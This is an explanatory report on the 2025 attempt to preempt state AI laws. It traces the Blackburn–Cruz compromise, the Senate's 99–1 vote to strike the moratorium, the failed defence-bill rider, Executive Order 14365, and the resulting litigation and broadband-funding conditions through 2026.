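A state that had accepted the money might have faced enforcement even under a lenient Commerce Department. Bullock and Arnold (2025) concluded in *The AI Moratorium*, a LawAI commentary, that private companies could probably enforce the ban themselves. The text forbade states to enforce AI laws, and it did not mention the department or limit the penalty to lost funding. Courts had read similar wording in the Airline Deregulation Act as allowing companies to sue for an injunction against state enforcement.

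A company that expected a state to act against it could have asked a federal court to declare the law unenforceable. If the state sued first, the company could have used the moratorium as a defence. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, argued that this right to sue also broke the reconciliation rules, which allowed the moratorium only as a "necessary term or condition" of federal spending. A state's promise not to enforce its AI laws could be a condition of a grant, but a company's right to sue could not, because the companies were not parties to the grant.

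They suggested an amendment making the loss of new BEAD money the only penalty. The problem remained in the text on 30 June, and the parliamentarian had apparently not ruled on it.

### The Blackburn–Cruz compromise

On 29 June Cruz and Senator Blackburn, one of the moratorium's leading Republican critics, agreed on a third version, which shortened the ban from ten years to five. According to eWeek's *Trump's 'Big, Beautiful Bill' Might Only Prevent State AI Laws*, the ban would apply only to states that claimed some of the new $500 million. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025) reported the next day that Cantwell still thought the text could put all $42.45 billion at risk and that Cruz still denied it.

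The compromise exempted state laws on unfair or deceptive business practices, children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, and a person's name, image, voice or likeness from the moratorium, according to Engadget's *Moratorium on state AI laws set to pass, with some exemptions*. Blackburn said in a statement carried by PYMNTS that Cruz had agreed to exempt laws that "protect kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals from the unintended consequences of AI".

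To be exempt, a law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. In ordinary usage, a burden is undue if it is heavier than the law's purpose justifies, and disproportionate if it falls more heavily on AI than on other technologies. Either kind of burden would disqualify a law. This condition is hard for AI laws to meet because legislators usually write them in response to something AI has made easier, so most of the burden falls on AI companies.

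Arnold and Bullock (2025) published *The AI Moratorium* on the evening of 29 June. They mainly examined whether the condition applied to every law on the list or only to the last item, common law, meaning the rules that judges develop through their decisions. They concluded that it applied to every item, partly because a comma separated it from the list. They also argued that common law is general by nature and unlikely to burden AI disproportionately, so a condition attached only to it would do little. On their reading, the laws that Blackburn wanted to protect would probably have lost their protection.

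They also identified a broader problem. Earlier drafts had exempted generally applicable laws without this test, but the compromise applied it to them. State laws on facial recognition or data protection could therefore have lost an exemption they had before Blackburn negotiated.

The R Street Institute, a free-market research group that supported the moratorium, rejected this reading in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*. It called the new list a clarification, because the moratorium already exempted generally applicable laws, and predicted that states would stretch the exemption to regulate AI under other names. The committee's Republicans had similarly said in *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text* that the optional program would not affect "tech-neutral" state laws, including those on consumer protection and intellectual property.

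LawAI's argument is stronger. R Street's prediction concerns laws that states might draft cleverly in the future, but Blackburn needed to protect laws that Tennessee had already passed. R Street also did not explain why a court should ignore the burden test when a company invoked it. The privacy group EPIC (2025) also thought that states arguably could not enforce the laws in question. The Senate struck the whole provision on 1 July, so no court interpreted the phrase.

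### Tennessee's ELVIS Act under each version

Suppose that Tennessee used the ELVIS Act, its ban on copying an artist's voice, against a company whose AI product imitates a country singer.

Under the House text, the company would have argued that the act regulates AI systems and that Tennessee could not enforce it before 2035. Tennessee could have replied that the act treats AI and other copying tools alike. That would have helped with the condition on comparable systems, but the act would have failed the condition that a law must help companies deploy AI, because its main purpose is to protect artists. Read literally, the text would have let Tennessee enforce only the parts of the act that carried criminal penalties.

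Under the Senate's 5 June draft, even those parts would have lost their special protection. Tennessee would have had to show that the act was a generally applicable law, which LawAI considered uncertain. Under the 27 June draft, the state could have refused its share of the $500 million and enforced the act as before. If it had taken the money and then lost the argument that the act was generally applicable in court, its whole broadband grant would have been at risk.

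The compromise explicitly exempted laws on voice and likeness, so Tennessee would start in a stronger position. The company would then argue under the burden test that AI companies bear nearly all the act's costs, as Arnold and Bullock believed they would. Tennessee would answer that the act forbids the same conduct for everyone and affects AI companies most because their products do most of the copying. A judge could accept either argument. Blackburn had negotiated the exemption largely for Tennessee's benefit, but the state would have to win this dispute before it could rely on it.

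### A frontier safety law under each version

A frontier safety law would have been much harder to defend as a generally applicable law exempt from the moratorium. California's SB 53, for example, combines transparency rules with whistleblower protections. The transparency rules apply to AI developers because they develop AI, so they are not generally applicable in the way a law against fraud is.

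The House ban would have blocked such rules for ten years. A legislature might have got around it by attaching criminal penalties to them, but the Senate's 5 June draft removed that option. The compromise shortened the ban to five years without adding catastrophic risk to the list of exemptions. A frontier AI law would therefore have failed before a court reached the burden test. California could have relied on older laws that protect whistleblowers in every industry, but probably not on new protections only for employees of AI developers.

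A state's best defence would have been to refuse the new money. LawAI expected that wealthy states inclined to regulate, such as California and New York, could do this and go on passing AI laws, while poorer and more rural states might accept the funds and stop. If Cruz was right about the text, the final moratorium would have done little to stop the states most likely to pass frontier safety laws, and it would not have created the single national standard that Lutnick promised. If Cantwell was right, California would have had to risk its whole broadband grant to enforce SB 53.

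States that accepted the money would have found it hard to reverse that decision. LawAI warned that if new dangers from AI later persuaded one of them to regulate, the Commerce Department could take back all the broadband money it had committed to that state.

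## How the Senate vote reached 99 to 1

On the morning of Monday 30 June 2025, the moratorium seemed to have enough Republican votes to survive in the Senate. By about 4 a.m. on Tuesday, it had lost all but one of them. State officials and campaign groups had spent six weeks arguing against it, but the outcome on the last day depended largely on Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. She had made a deal on Sunday to save the moratorium, then led the amendment to delete it on Monday night.

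### Six weeks of letters and lobbying

State attorneys general organised against the moratorium before the House voted on it. On 16 May, 40 of them wrote to Congress that the ban would remove state protections without putting a workable federal framework in their place. Jonathan Skrmetti, Tennessee's Republican attorney general, co-led the letter with colleagues from Colorado, New Hampshire and Vermont, according to his office's *TN Attorney General Co-Leads Bipartisan Letter to Congress Opposing Budget Amendment* (2025). Blackburn's own state was therefore helping to lead the opposition six weeks before she made her deal.

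Later accounts differ on how many attorneys general signed. *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win* (Blackburn, 2025) gives 37. *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, from Senator Cantwell's side of the Senate Commerce Committee, gives 40. Both are correct, because the 40 signatories include the attorneys general of the District of Columbia, American Samoa and the U.S. Virgin Islands, which leaves 37 from states.

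The 13 states whose attorneys general did not sign the first letter include Texas, Missouri and Kentucky, the home states of Senators Cruz, Hawley and Paul, but Hawley and Paul still opposed the moratorium. On 23 June the attorneys general of California, Connecticut, Delaware, New Jersey, Oregon and Vermont, all of whom had signed the first letter, sent the Senate's leaders a second one about privacy. Fox Rothschild's *Six State Attorney Generals Object to Proposed AI Enforcement Moratorium* (2025) reports that they answered the industry's main complaint by arguing that states regularly build on one another's laws and that fears of a patchwork were overstated.

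Public Citizen's *Bipartisan Opposition to Cruz's AI Moratorium Gains Momentum* reported that 260 state legislators from both parties also opposed the moratorium. On 27 June, Governor Sanders and 16 other Republican governors sent their letter against it. The letter probably mattered most to Republican senators, because the governors had praised the rest of the budget bill. A senator could cite them and vote against the moratorium without appearing to desert President Trump.

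Parents whose children had died after being harmed online also wrote to Congress that week. One was Megan Garcia of Florida, who is suing a chatbot company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. She called the moratorium a licence to market dangerous products "with impunity" (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, Associated Press).

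Not all AI companies wanted the moratorium. Sam Altman of OpenAI told Cruz at a hearing in May that it was hard to imagine complying with 50 sets of rules. Anthropic lobbied against the provision, reportedly to the White House's annoyance, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, criticised it in a New York Times article in June, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. The American Innovators Network supported the moratorium, meeting Senate offices and running a campaign of emails, calls and texts.

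In the Senate, Cantwell sought Blackburn's support early. On 18 June the two senators held a virtual press conference with Skrmetti and Nick Brown, the Democratic attorney general of Washington, to warn about AI fraud and other harms. On 24 June Hawley promised on Steve Bannon's *War Room* to remove the moratorium from the bill, through a separate bill if necessary. The next day Blackburn wrote to the Senate majority leader, John Thune, opposing the moratorium, and Hawley also signed the letter, according to people familiar with it cited in The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025).

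Republicans also had to think about the House, which would vote again on whatever the Senate passed. Marjorie Taylor Greene had said in early June that she would vote against the whole budget bill if the moratorium was still in it. The Tech Oversight Project (2025) quoted her calling it a "poison pill". The Republican majority in the House was so small that the party had to take her threat seriously.

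Blackburn had been trying to get better terms from Cruz all week. By Friday 27 June she had given up, and her office told Axios that she would offer an amendment to remove "this misguided provision". Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reports that she had already proposed a shorter pause with exemptions for certain laws, roughly what Cruz offered her two days later.

### The last 48 hours

On Sunday 29 June Blackburn and Cruz announced their compromise, a five-year pause that exempted laws protecting children and performers. Blackburn agreed partly because she thought it would help persuade Cruz to advance her Kids Online Safety Act, according to a Politico report cited in Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*. Trump reportedly approved the deal.

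Late that evening, LawAI published its analysis, arguing that the burden test would probably disqualify the laws Blackburn wanted to protect. On Monday, advocacy groups passed the analysis to Senate leaders. The coalition of over 130 organizations (2025) made the same argument in a letter to all senators, dated the same day.

Tina Nguyen reconstructed the rest of Monday in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* for The Verge, largely from interviews with Bannon, Mike Davis and Republican lobbyists. At 8 a.m. Davis phoned Bannon and asked for the first hour of *War Room*. Bannon hesitated because he had a long list of other provisions to campaign on and assumed that if Blackburn accepted the compromise, his audience could too. Davis told him that the compromise was "actually worse than the original". They attacked it on air for hours and urged listeners to call their senators.

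When Davis went off air that morning, Bannon spoke to Blackburn by phone. He says he told her that his audience loved her and would make as many calls as she needed, and that she did not have to compromise. By 2 p.m. Republican lobbyists for the technology industry had heard that she might move to strike the provision. Around 6 p.m. Bannon announced on his programme that she had changed sides, while a Republican aide was still telling reporters that she supported the deal.

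Blackburn confirmed the change at about 8 p.m. *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes her statement that the wording was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". An hour later she filed an amendment to delete the moratorium, which Cantwell co-sponsored. Susan Collins of Maine, a moderate Republican, and Ed Markey of Massachusetts, a Democrat, also co-sponsored it, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025).

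Cruz had not given up, and told a reporter at about 10 p.m. that "the night is young." The Senate was holding a "vote-a-rama", a session in which senators can force votes on an unlimited number of amendments to a budget bill, and Cruz's allies hoped that Trump would publicly endorse the compromise. Nguyen reports a rumour that Trump would do so at 1 a.m., but by 3 a.m. it was becoming clear that he would say nothing.

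The Senate voted shortly after 4 a.m. on Tuesday 1 July. It adopted Blackburn's amendment, number 2814, by 99 votes to 1, according to Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025). By then senators had voted at least 45 times in the session, the most in American history. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that hers was the only amendment they had adopted, so Republicans had held together against every other attempt to change the bill.

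### Counting the votes

Republicans held 53 seats and Democrats 47. Blackburn's amendment needed a majority, so a tie would have defeated it and kept the moratorium unless the vice president had voted for it. The table assumes that all 47 Democrats would have voted to strike the moratorium. The Texas Tribune found before the weekend that most of them supported doing so.

| Republicans voting with the Democrats | To strike | To keep |
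|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 53 |
| Hawley and Paul | 49 | 51 |
| Hawley, Paul and Blackburn | 50 | 50 |
| Hawley, Paul, Blackburn and Collins | 51 | 49 |
| Hawley, Paul, Collins and Ron Johnson, without Blackburn | 51 | 49 |
| Actual vote on 1 July | 99 | 1 |

Hawley and Paul alone could not remove the moratorium. Blackburn's vote brought the Senate to a tie, and Collins's would have broken it. Nguyen calls the count at that point an unofficial deadlock and says four Republican defections were enough to remove the moratorium.

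Her count leaves out Ron Johnson of Wisconsin. The Texas Tribune listed him among the moratorium's "most ardent opponents" on 27 June, and Woolf also names him among the Republicans who rebelled. If his opposition was firm, Blackburn's reversal gave the opponents a majority before Collins declared her position. John Cornyn of Texas was a possible sixth defector because he worried about the moratorium's effect on his state's new AI law.

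Cruz said afterwards that the deal could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it. It could well have passed, but only narrowly. With Blackburn on his side and Hawley and Paul against him, Cruz would have had at most 51 votes to 49, and he would have lost if Johnson and Collins had both voted to strike. They might not have, because Blackburn's agreement would have reassured other Republicans, and Collins signed the amendment only after Blackburn had left the deal.

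### Why almost every senator voted with the winners

Once the moratorium had clearly lost, its supporters had little reason to defend it. Cruz suggested that the Senate adopt the amendment by voice vote, in which senators call out aye or no and neither names nor totals are recorded. Axios (2025) reported that Blackburn asked for a recorded vote instead. Senators who had been ready to support the compromise that morning now had to choose publicly between backing a provision that was going to fail and siding with the 17 Republican governors who opposed it. Cruz was among the 99 who voted to strike the moratorium, which was his own provision.

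Cruz had withdrawn the compromise, a five-year pause with exemptions, so the amendment struck the earlier ten-year version, which even he had agreed to soften. A senator who favored the compromise could therefore vote for the amendment without contradicting that position.

Trump had not publicly endorsed the moratorium, which also made it easier for Republicans to vote to strike it. Thom Tillis of North Carolina had just criticised the budget bill, and Trump had, in Nguyen's account, forced him into retirement. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which had proposed a ten-year moratorium in 2024, told her on Monday that many Republicans feared a primary challenge if they opposed Trump's priorities. That fear would have helped Cruz if Trump had endorsed the moratorium.

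Republican leaders also had reason to drop the provision. They wanted to pass the budget bill by 4 July, and with Paul and Tillis planning to vote against it, they could lose only one more Republican vote, according to The Washington Times (2025). A fight over AI put at risk the tax cuts they cared about most, and the bill still had to return to the House, where Greene opposed the provision.

Tillis cast the only vote to keep the moratorium, though he planned to vote against the bill that contained it. He had said on Sunday that not running for reelection gave him the freedom to "call balls and strikes as I see fit". Some of the Republicans who voted to remove the moratorium may have agreed with him about AI.

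The 99 votes overstate the Senate's opposition to preemption. The firm opponents were probably nearly all the Democrats and four or five Republicans, a little over 50 senators in total. Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that an amended moratorium had momentum until Blackburn left the deal. James Steyer of Common Sense Media, who had campaigned against the moratorium, agreed that it had seemed likely to survive only hours earlier. Blackburn herself, though on the winning side, opposed it only conditionally.

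Supporters of preemption could reasonably ignore the size of the defeat. Within days of the vote, Representative Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, whose House committee had put the ban in the original bill, said he would pursue preemption by another route. Cruz had already made similar comments, and Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation, said "we're just getting started".

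### What changed Blackburn's mind

Nguyen credits Bannon and Davis. Republican staffers and conservative technology lobbyists who were trying to track the votes through the night told her that the result was "entirely due" to the two men's influence. Some of them had been on the losing side and had no obvious reason to flatter the winners. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, one of the safety groups in the campaign, also told her that events had "basically" gone as Bannon and Davis described.

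The evidence from Davis and Bannon themselves is weaker. Davis told Nguyen that 3,000 people had contacted their senators 9,000 times. That averages 90 contacts per Senate office, or about 170 if listeners contacted only Republicans. An office would notice that many contacts in a day, but they do not show widespread public opposition, and the figures come from Davis himself. Bannon's account of his call with Blackburn is also uncorroborated, and after Nguyen's article appeared, her spokesperson disputed that he had persuaded her to leave the deal.

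Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, spread the credit more widely. Its editor had written on Monday that the AI safety movement kept "losing every single major policy fight", and acknowledged on Friday that it had just won one. In his account, LawAI showed that the text might not do what Blackburn wanted, and other groups took that finding to the Senate's leaders while Bannon and Davis called her office. He thought she might not have changed her mind without the campaign and coalition-building by Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation, LawAI and others.

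Blackburn's explanation is closer to Transformer's. Her statement on Monday night blamed the wording, and on Tuesday she said there had been "problems with the language". Her 7 July article credited nobody in particular. It mentioned the attorneys general and governors but not her own compromise, LawAI or Bannon. Her silence about Bannon proves little, since senators seldom say publicly that a podcast changed their vote.

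A change in Blackburn's wording supports Davis. On Friday Blackburn's spokesperson spoke of protecting "creators, kids, and all individuals", and on Sunday Blackburn spoke of "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals". Her statement on Monday night listed "kids, creators, and conservatives". Davis had argued since at least 23 June that the moratorium would let technology companies censor conservatives by ignoring laws in Florida and Texas. Blackburn may have raised this familiar complaint on her own, but the phrase suggests that by Monday evening she was addressing Davis's audience as well as Nashville's musicians.

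The order of events also counts against the idea that anyone converted her. She had opposed the moratorium in June beside her state's attorney general, and on Friday she still planned to strike it. She departed from that position only with the weekend's deal, and she returned to it on Monday. Most likely, LawAI's analysis removed her reason for accepting the deal, which was to protect children and performers. Bannon then made it politically safer to abandon a colleague's deal that the president liked. Nobody outside her office can say which mattered more, but "entirely due" is too strong.

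Davis may have known of LawAI's argument before he phoned Bannon. His claim that the compromise was worse than the original matches LawAI's finding that the new burden test also applied to general laws that earlier drafts had exempted outright. The Consumer Federation of America made the same complaint on Monday. Nguyen does not say where Davis got the idea, and a lawyer could have reached it by reading the text.

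Davis also claims some credit for Trump's silence, saying he told "key people in the Trump administration" not to support the deal. Cruz, however, said that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement" when they spoke on Monday night. Both accounts can be true. Trump may have liked the deal but declined to fight for it, perhaps because he cared more about passing the budget bill on time.

### Coordination and parallel effort

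More than 130 groups signed the 30 June letter less than a day after Blackburn and Cruz released their text. Common Sense Media, Encode, the Young People's Alliance and Americans for Responsible Innovation headed the list, which also included Greenpeace USA, the NAACP, a teachers' union, the Christian conservative Center for Arizona Policy and the Institute for Family Studies. So many signatures in so little time suggest that the organisers had built the coalition in the preceding weeks and needed only a new letter.

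On Monday, Cantwell's office collected these groups' objections to the compromise in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, which included groups ranging from a dockworkers' union to the National Conference of State Legislatures. Americans for Responsible Innovation made the argument most likely to persuade Blackburn, warning that the "disproportionate burden" test endangered even Tennessee's ELVIS Act. Cantwell and Markey had already filed an amendment to strike the provision, and Cantwell reintroduced the amendment with Blackburn that night.

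Bannon and Davis worked mostly apart from this effort, and Davis's Article III Project did not sign the letter. Neither Nguyen nor Transformer describes a joint plan between the two men and the safety groups. Transformer describes the calls and the legal argument as simultaneous, while Nguyen does not mention LawAI's analysis. There were looser links. The Tech Oversight Project had circulated Davis's and Greene's remarks in a list of signs that Republicans were turning against the moratorium. Brendan Steinhauser's Alliance for Secure AI planned advertisements on Fox News streaming and Newsmax to remind conservatives of past warnings about superhuman AI, including some by Cruz.

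The partners all wanted the Senate to delete the same provision, so they did not need a closer arrangement. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, noted in the institute's *Why the AI Moratorium's Defeat May Signal a New Political Era* that such groups easily agree on what they oppose but have a harder time agreeing on what they want. Davis could talk about censorship and Greene about states' rights without having to accept each other's reasons.

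The safety groups adjusted their message the most. Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Future of Life Institute all signed the 30 June letter, which focused on children, artists, consumers and families and did not mention catastrophic risk or loss of control.

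## The defence-bill attempt and the executive order of December 2025

In November 2025, within five months of preemption's defeat in the Senate, Republican leaders in the House tried to attach a ban on state AI laws to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets military policy. They gave up at the start of December. On 11 December, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which did not need a vote in Congress and directed several federal agencies to act against state AI laws.

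### The rider to the defence bill

Members of Congress often attach provisions on other subjects, called riders, to the defence bill because it passes every year and few members want to vote against the armed forces. By late November the House and Senate Armed Services Committees were negotiating the bill's final text, which each chamber normally accepts or rejects as a whole. Opponents could not expect another chance like Blackburn's amendment in July, so they had to keep the ban out of the text.

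The ban would also be harder to pass in the defence bill, which, unlike the budget bill, would need 60 Senate votes to end debate. The ban's supporters would therefore need at least seven Democrats even if all 53 Republicans voted with them, and Hawley was certain not to.

According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, led a last-minute push for the rider. Major AI developers backed a single federal standard. Trump said he would accept preemption in the defence bill or in a separate bill. On 4 December, Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) reported that it was still unclear what the ban would have contained. A senator worried about laws on children or performers therefore had no list of exemptions to check.

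More than 250 organisations opposed the rider, as did Bannon and Governors DeSantis and Sanders. In *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation described the opposition as a coalition of state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers. Hawley told fellow Republicans that most of the states protecting children from AI had Republican majorities and governors, and asked, "Why would we want to cut their legs out from under them?" The Washington Stand, a Christian conservative news site, carried his remarks.

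On 2 December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, told reporters that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) treated this as a defeat for Sacks and a coalition of technology companies. Hawley replied on X that the provision was "terrible" and should stay out. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said the industry had "activated a movement that clapped back", according to MLex's *US AI policy group celebrates state AI law preemption dropping from NDAA* (2025).

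Scalise said that his party was "still looking at other places" for preemption. The need for Democratic votes probably mattered as much as the campaign did, because Republican leaders could not have passed the rider on their own. Because the attempt ended quietly, no senator had to vote on preemption a second time.

Trump already had an alternative in a draft executive order, which had leaked during the negotiations. House Republican leaders asked him to hold it back while they worked on the defence bill, according to a press report that the blog Spiegelstuff (2025) reposted. He signed the order nine days after Scalise spoke.

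### What an executive order can do

Through an executive order, a president can tell executive-branch officials how to use powers that the Constitution or Congress has already given them, but cannot repeal a state law. When Trump announced his plans, Governor DeSantis argued that only Congress could preempt state legislation. Four days after the signing, Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, wrote that the president had no authority to "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast.

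The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), largely concedes the point. Its opening section calls for Congress to create a "minimally burdensome national standard" and presents the other measures as a way to check "onerous and excessive" state laws until then. Its closing section requires officials to carry out the order "consistent with applicable law". The force of each clause therefore depends on the existing legal authority behind it.

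### The litigation task force

Section 3 of the order gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The Justice Department needed no new power for this, since it already sues states over laws it considers unlawful. AI Law Wiki's *XAI Corp v Weiser* dates the task force to January 2026, which would mean it was set up on schedule.

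The task force still needs a valid legal ground to challenge a state law. One of the two that Trump specifically named is that existing federal regulations preempt the state law, but Congress had passed no general AI law, so there was little federal regulation for a state to contradict.

The other argument is that the state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce. Courts have long read Congress's power over interstate commerce as limiting the states even where Congress has passed no law, mainly to stop them from favouring their own businesses. But in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law on the sale of pork, although most of the farmers who had to change their methods worked in other states. After that decision, an AI developer's similar complaint that California's rules affect the whole country is unlikely to be enough to overturn them.

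### The suits over Colorado's AI Act

Trump's order singled out only one state law, Colorado's AI Act. It claimed that the act's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" might force AI models to produce false results. On 9 April 2026, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, over the act. Its six constitutional claims were based on free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*.

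On 24 April the Justice Department (2026) asked to join the case, the task force's first known action in court. It objected to two features of the act under the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, and did not argue that federal law preempted the act. Colorado required companies to prevent unintentional "disparate impact", such as when a hiring tool that ignores race still rejects more applicants of one race. The state also exempted some systems meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

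This argument requires no help from Congress, but it applies to only a narrow group of laws. A victory would threaten state rules against discriminatory software but not California's SB 53, which does not deal with race or sex. Harmeet Dhillon, the assistant attorney general for civil rights, attacked the Colorado act as "woke DEI ideology", a complaint that many populists who oppose preemption would share.

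xAI and Weiser jointly asked the court to pause enforcement of the law, and on 27 April the court barred Weiser from opening any investigation or case under it until 14 days after ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. The order also covers any replacement for the act. Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) notes that the order limits enforcement but does not invalidate the statute.

### Colorado's replacement law

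Colorado's legislators took up a replacement on 1 May, a week after the Justice Department intervened. The House passed it 57 to 6 and the Senate gave final approval 34 to 1, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Governor Polis signed it on 14 May, about six weeks before the original act would have taken effect.

According to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), legislators removed the duty to take reasonable care against discrimination, the risk-management programme, the yearly impact assessment, and the duty to report problems to the attorney general within 90 days.

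The original act would have required an employer that uses software to rank job applicants to assess that software for discrimination every year. From January 2027, the employer must instead tell applicants that it uses such software and, within 30 days of rejecting someone, explain the software's part in the decision. The applicant can then correct wrong personal data and ask for a human to reconsider, to the extent that this is "commercially reasonable". Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation first.

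The employer no longer has to look for a discriminatory pattern, and a single applicant is unlikely to notice one. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

The lawsuit only partly explains this retreat. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) attributes it partly to the lawsuit and partly to pressure from industry, but Polis had already asked for changes when he signed the original act in 2024, and he soon set up a working group to draft them. An April report on ArcaMax, a news syndication site, described lawmakers preparing their third attempt at a rewrite, with both the technology industry and the groups that wanted AI regulation unhappy with the existing rules. Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader and a sponsor of the new bill, called the 2024 act "pretty aggressive" and said he had perhaps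 been ahead of his time, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

Colorado would probably have weakened the act anyway. The suit made it riskier to leave the old version in place, and it came with only a few weeks left in the legislative session. The Trump administration got the result it wanted in the one state its order had named, but no precedent to use against other states.

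The case was still open at the end of November. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reported on 27 November that Colorado had just adopted its final rules, which gave xAI 28 days to seek an injunction. If xAI seeks one, the law could take effect on 1 January 2027 with nobody able to enforce it.

### What the courts had decided by December 2026

The only ruling on an injunction came in a suit that xAI brought alone in Minnesota. The state had banned "nudification" tools, which turn a picture of a clothed person into a realistic nude, with penalties of $500,000 for each violation. xAI argued that the ban violated the First Amendment. On 4 September a federal judge refused to block it. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, he held that xAI had waited nearly three months after the law was signed and had not shown irreparable harm, and he did not say who was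 likely to win on the constitutional question.

Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that the judge found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favoured the state. xAI has appealed. The decision is mildly encouraging for laws against sexual images, which have the widest support of all state AI laws, but it is little evidence of how a frontier safety law would fare in court.

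No court had endorsed the administration's theories of preemption. On 29 November, Broadband Breakfast still listed as an open question whether the task force or the Federal Trade Commission would obtain a ruling before Congress wrote a statute.

### The list of onerous laws

In Section 4 of the order, Trump told the secretary of commerce to publish, within 90 days, an evaluation identifying "onerous" state AI laws. He cited the department's existing powers over telecommunications policy, which allow it to study and advise. The department can therefore publish its opinion of a state law without new legislation, but the opinion does not change anyone's legal duties.

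The list determines which laws are referred to the task force, which states lose broadband money and when the Federal Communications Commission's deadline starts to run. At a minimum, it must include laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment or any other part of the Constitution.

The disclosure test should worry AI safety groups most. SB 53 consists largely of disclosure duties, so the department could list it as onerous by calling those duties compelled speech. A court might well disagree, because judges often let states require companies to publish plain facts about their products. But the department can list a law without a judge's approval.

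Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) noted that the list was due on 11 March. The Justice Department did not need the list to act against Colorado.

### Broadband money and other grants

Section 5, like Cruz's proposal in June, tied federal broadband money to state AI laws. The BEAD programme pays mainly for building networks, but the states' plans left about $21 billion of its $42.45 billion unspent, partly because the administration pushed down construction costs. States had expected to use such "non-deployment" funds for purposes such as training workers, connecting patients to doctors and helping small rural businesses. Trump told the Commerce Department to make states with onerous AI laws ineligible for this money "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

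The clause exempts the money for building networks, so a state risks less than it would have under the harshest reading of Cruz's text, but it could still lose a lot. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reports that New Hampshire received $18.6 million for construction and has nearly $200 million left over. If the state's AI laws appeared on the list, it could lose that leftover money, which is more than ten times what it is spending on networks.

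The clause relies on the department's authority to run BEAD under the 2021 statute, which does not mention AI. The Supreme Court requires conditions on federal grants to be clear to the states when they accept the money. A state that lost its funds could also point out in court that the Senate considered a nearly identical condition in July 2025 and deleted it by 99 votes to 1. That vote would help the state but not decide the case, because courts are wary of reading much into what Congress declined to pass.

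No state could bring such a case yet, because the department had not named any states. Commerce Secretary Lutnick told senators in April that guidance on the leftover money would come within a couple of months. In June, Arielle Roth, who runs the programme, promised it by the end of the summer. Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026) reported on 3 September that she had released rules only for another round of construction, and that the guidance still had to specify which states would be disqualified by their AI laws. On 30 September six senators, including the Republicans Susan Collins and Bill Cassidy, pressed the department to publish the guidance.

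The delay hurt states with no AI laws as much as those with many, which gave Republicans a reason to complain that had nothing to do with AI. It also left legislators unsure whether a new law would cost their state money.

A dispute in California indicates how the administration could apply such a condition. Governor Newsom had until 1 November 2026 to accept a $1.42 billion broadband construction grant. Accepting it would bar the state from enforcing its internet regulations for 14 years, according to Dayen (2026), in *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections*. The terms concerned internet rules, not AI laws, but the contract would bind California for longer than the House's ten-year statutory moratorium would have.

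Trump also told every federal agency to review its discretionary grants, where officials have some choice over who receives the money. Agencies were to decide whether they could make these grants conditional on a state not passing a conflicting AI law, or signing a "binding agreement" not to enforce one while the grant lasted. A state that signed enough of these agreements would have accepted something close to the moratorium. The statute that created each grant would have to allow the condition, and many agencies would struggle to connect AI regulation to grants for roads or crop research.

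### The Federal Communications Commission

Section 6 required the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to open a proceeding within 90 days of the publication of the Commerce Department's list. The proceeding would consider whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

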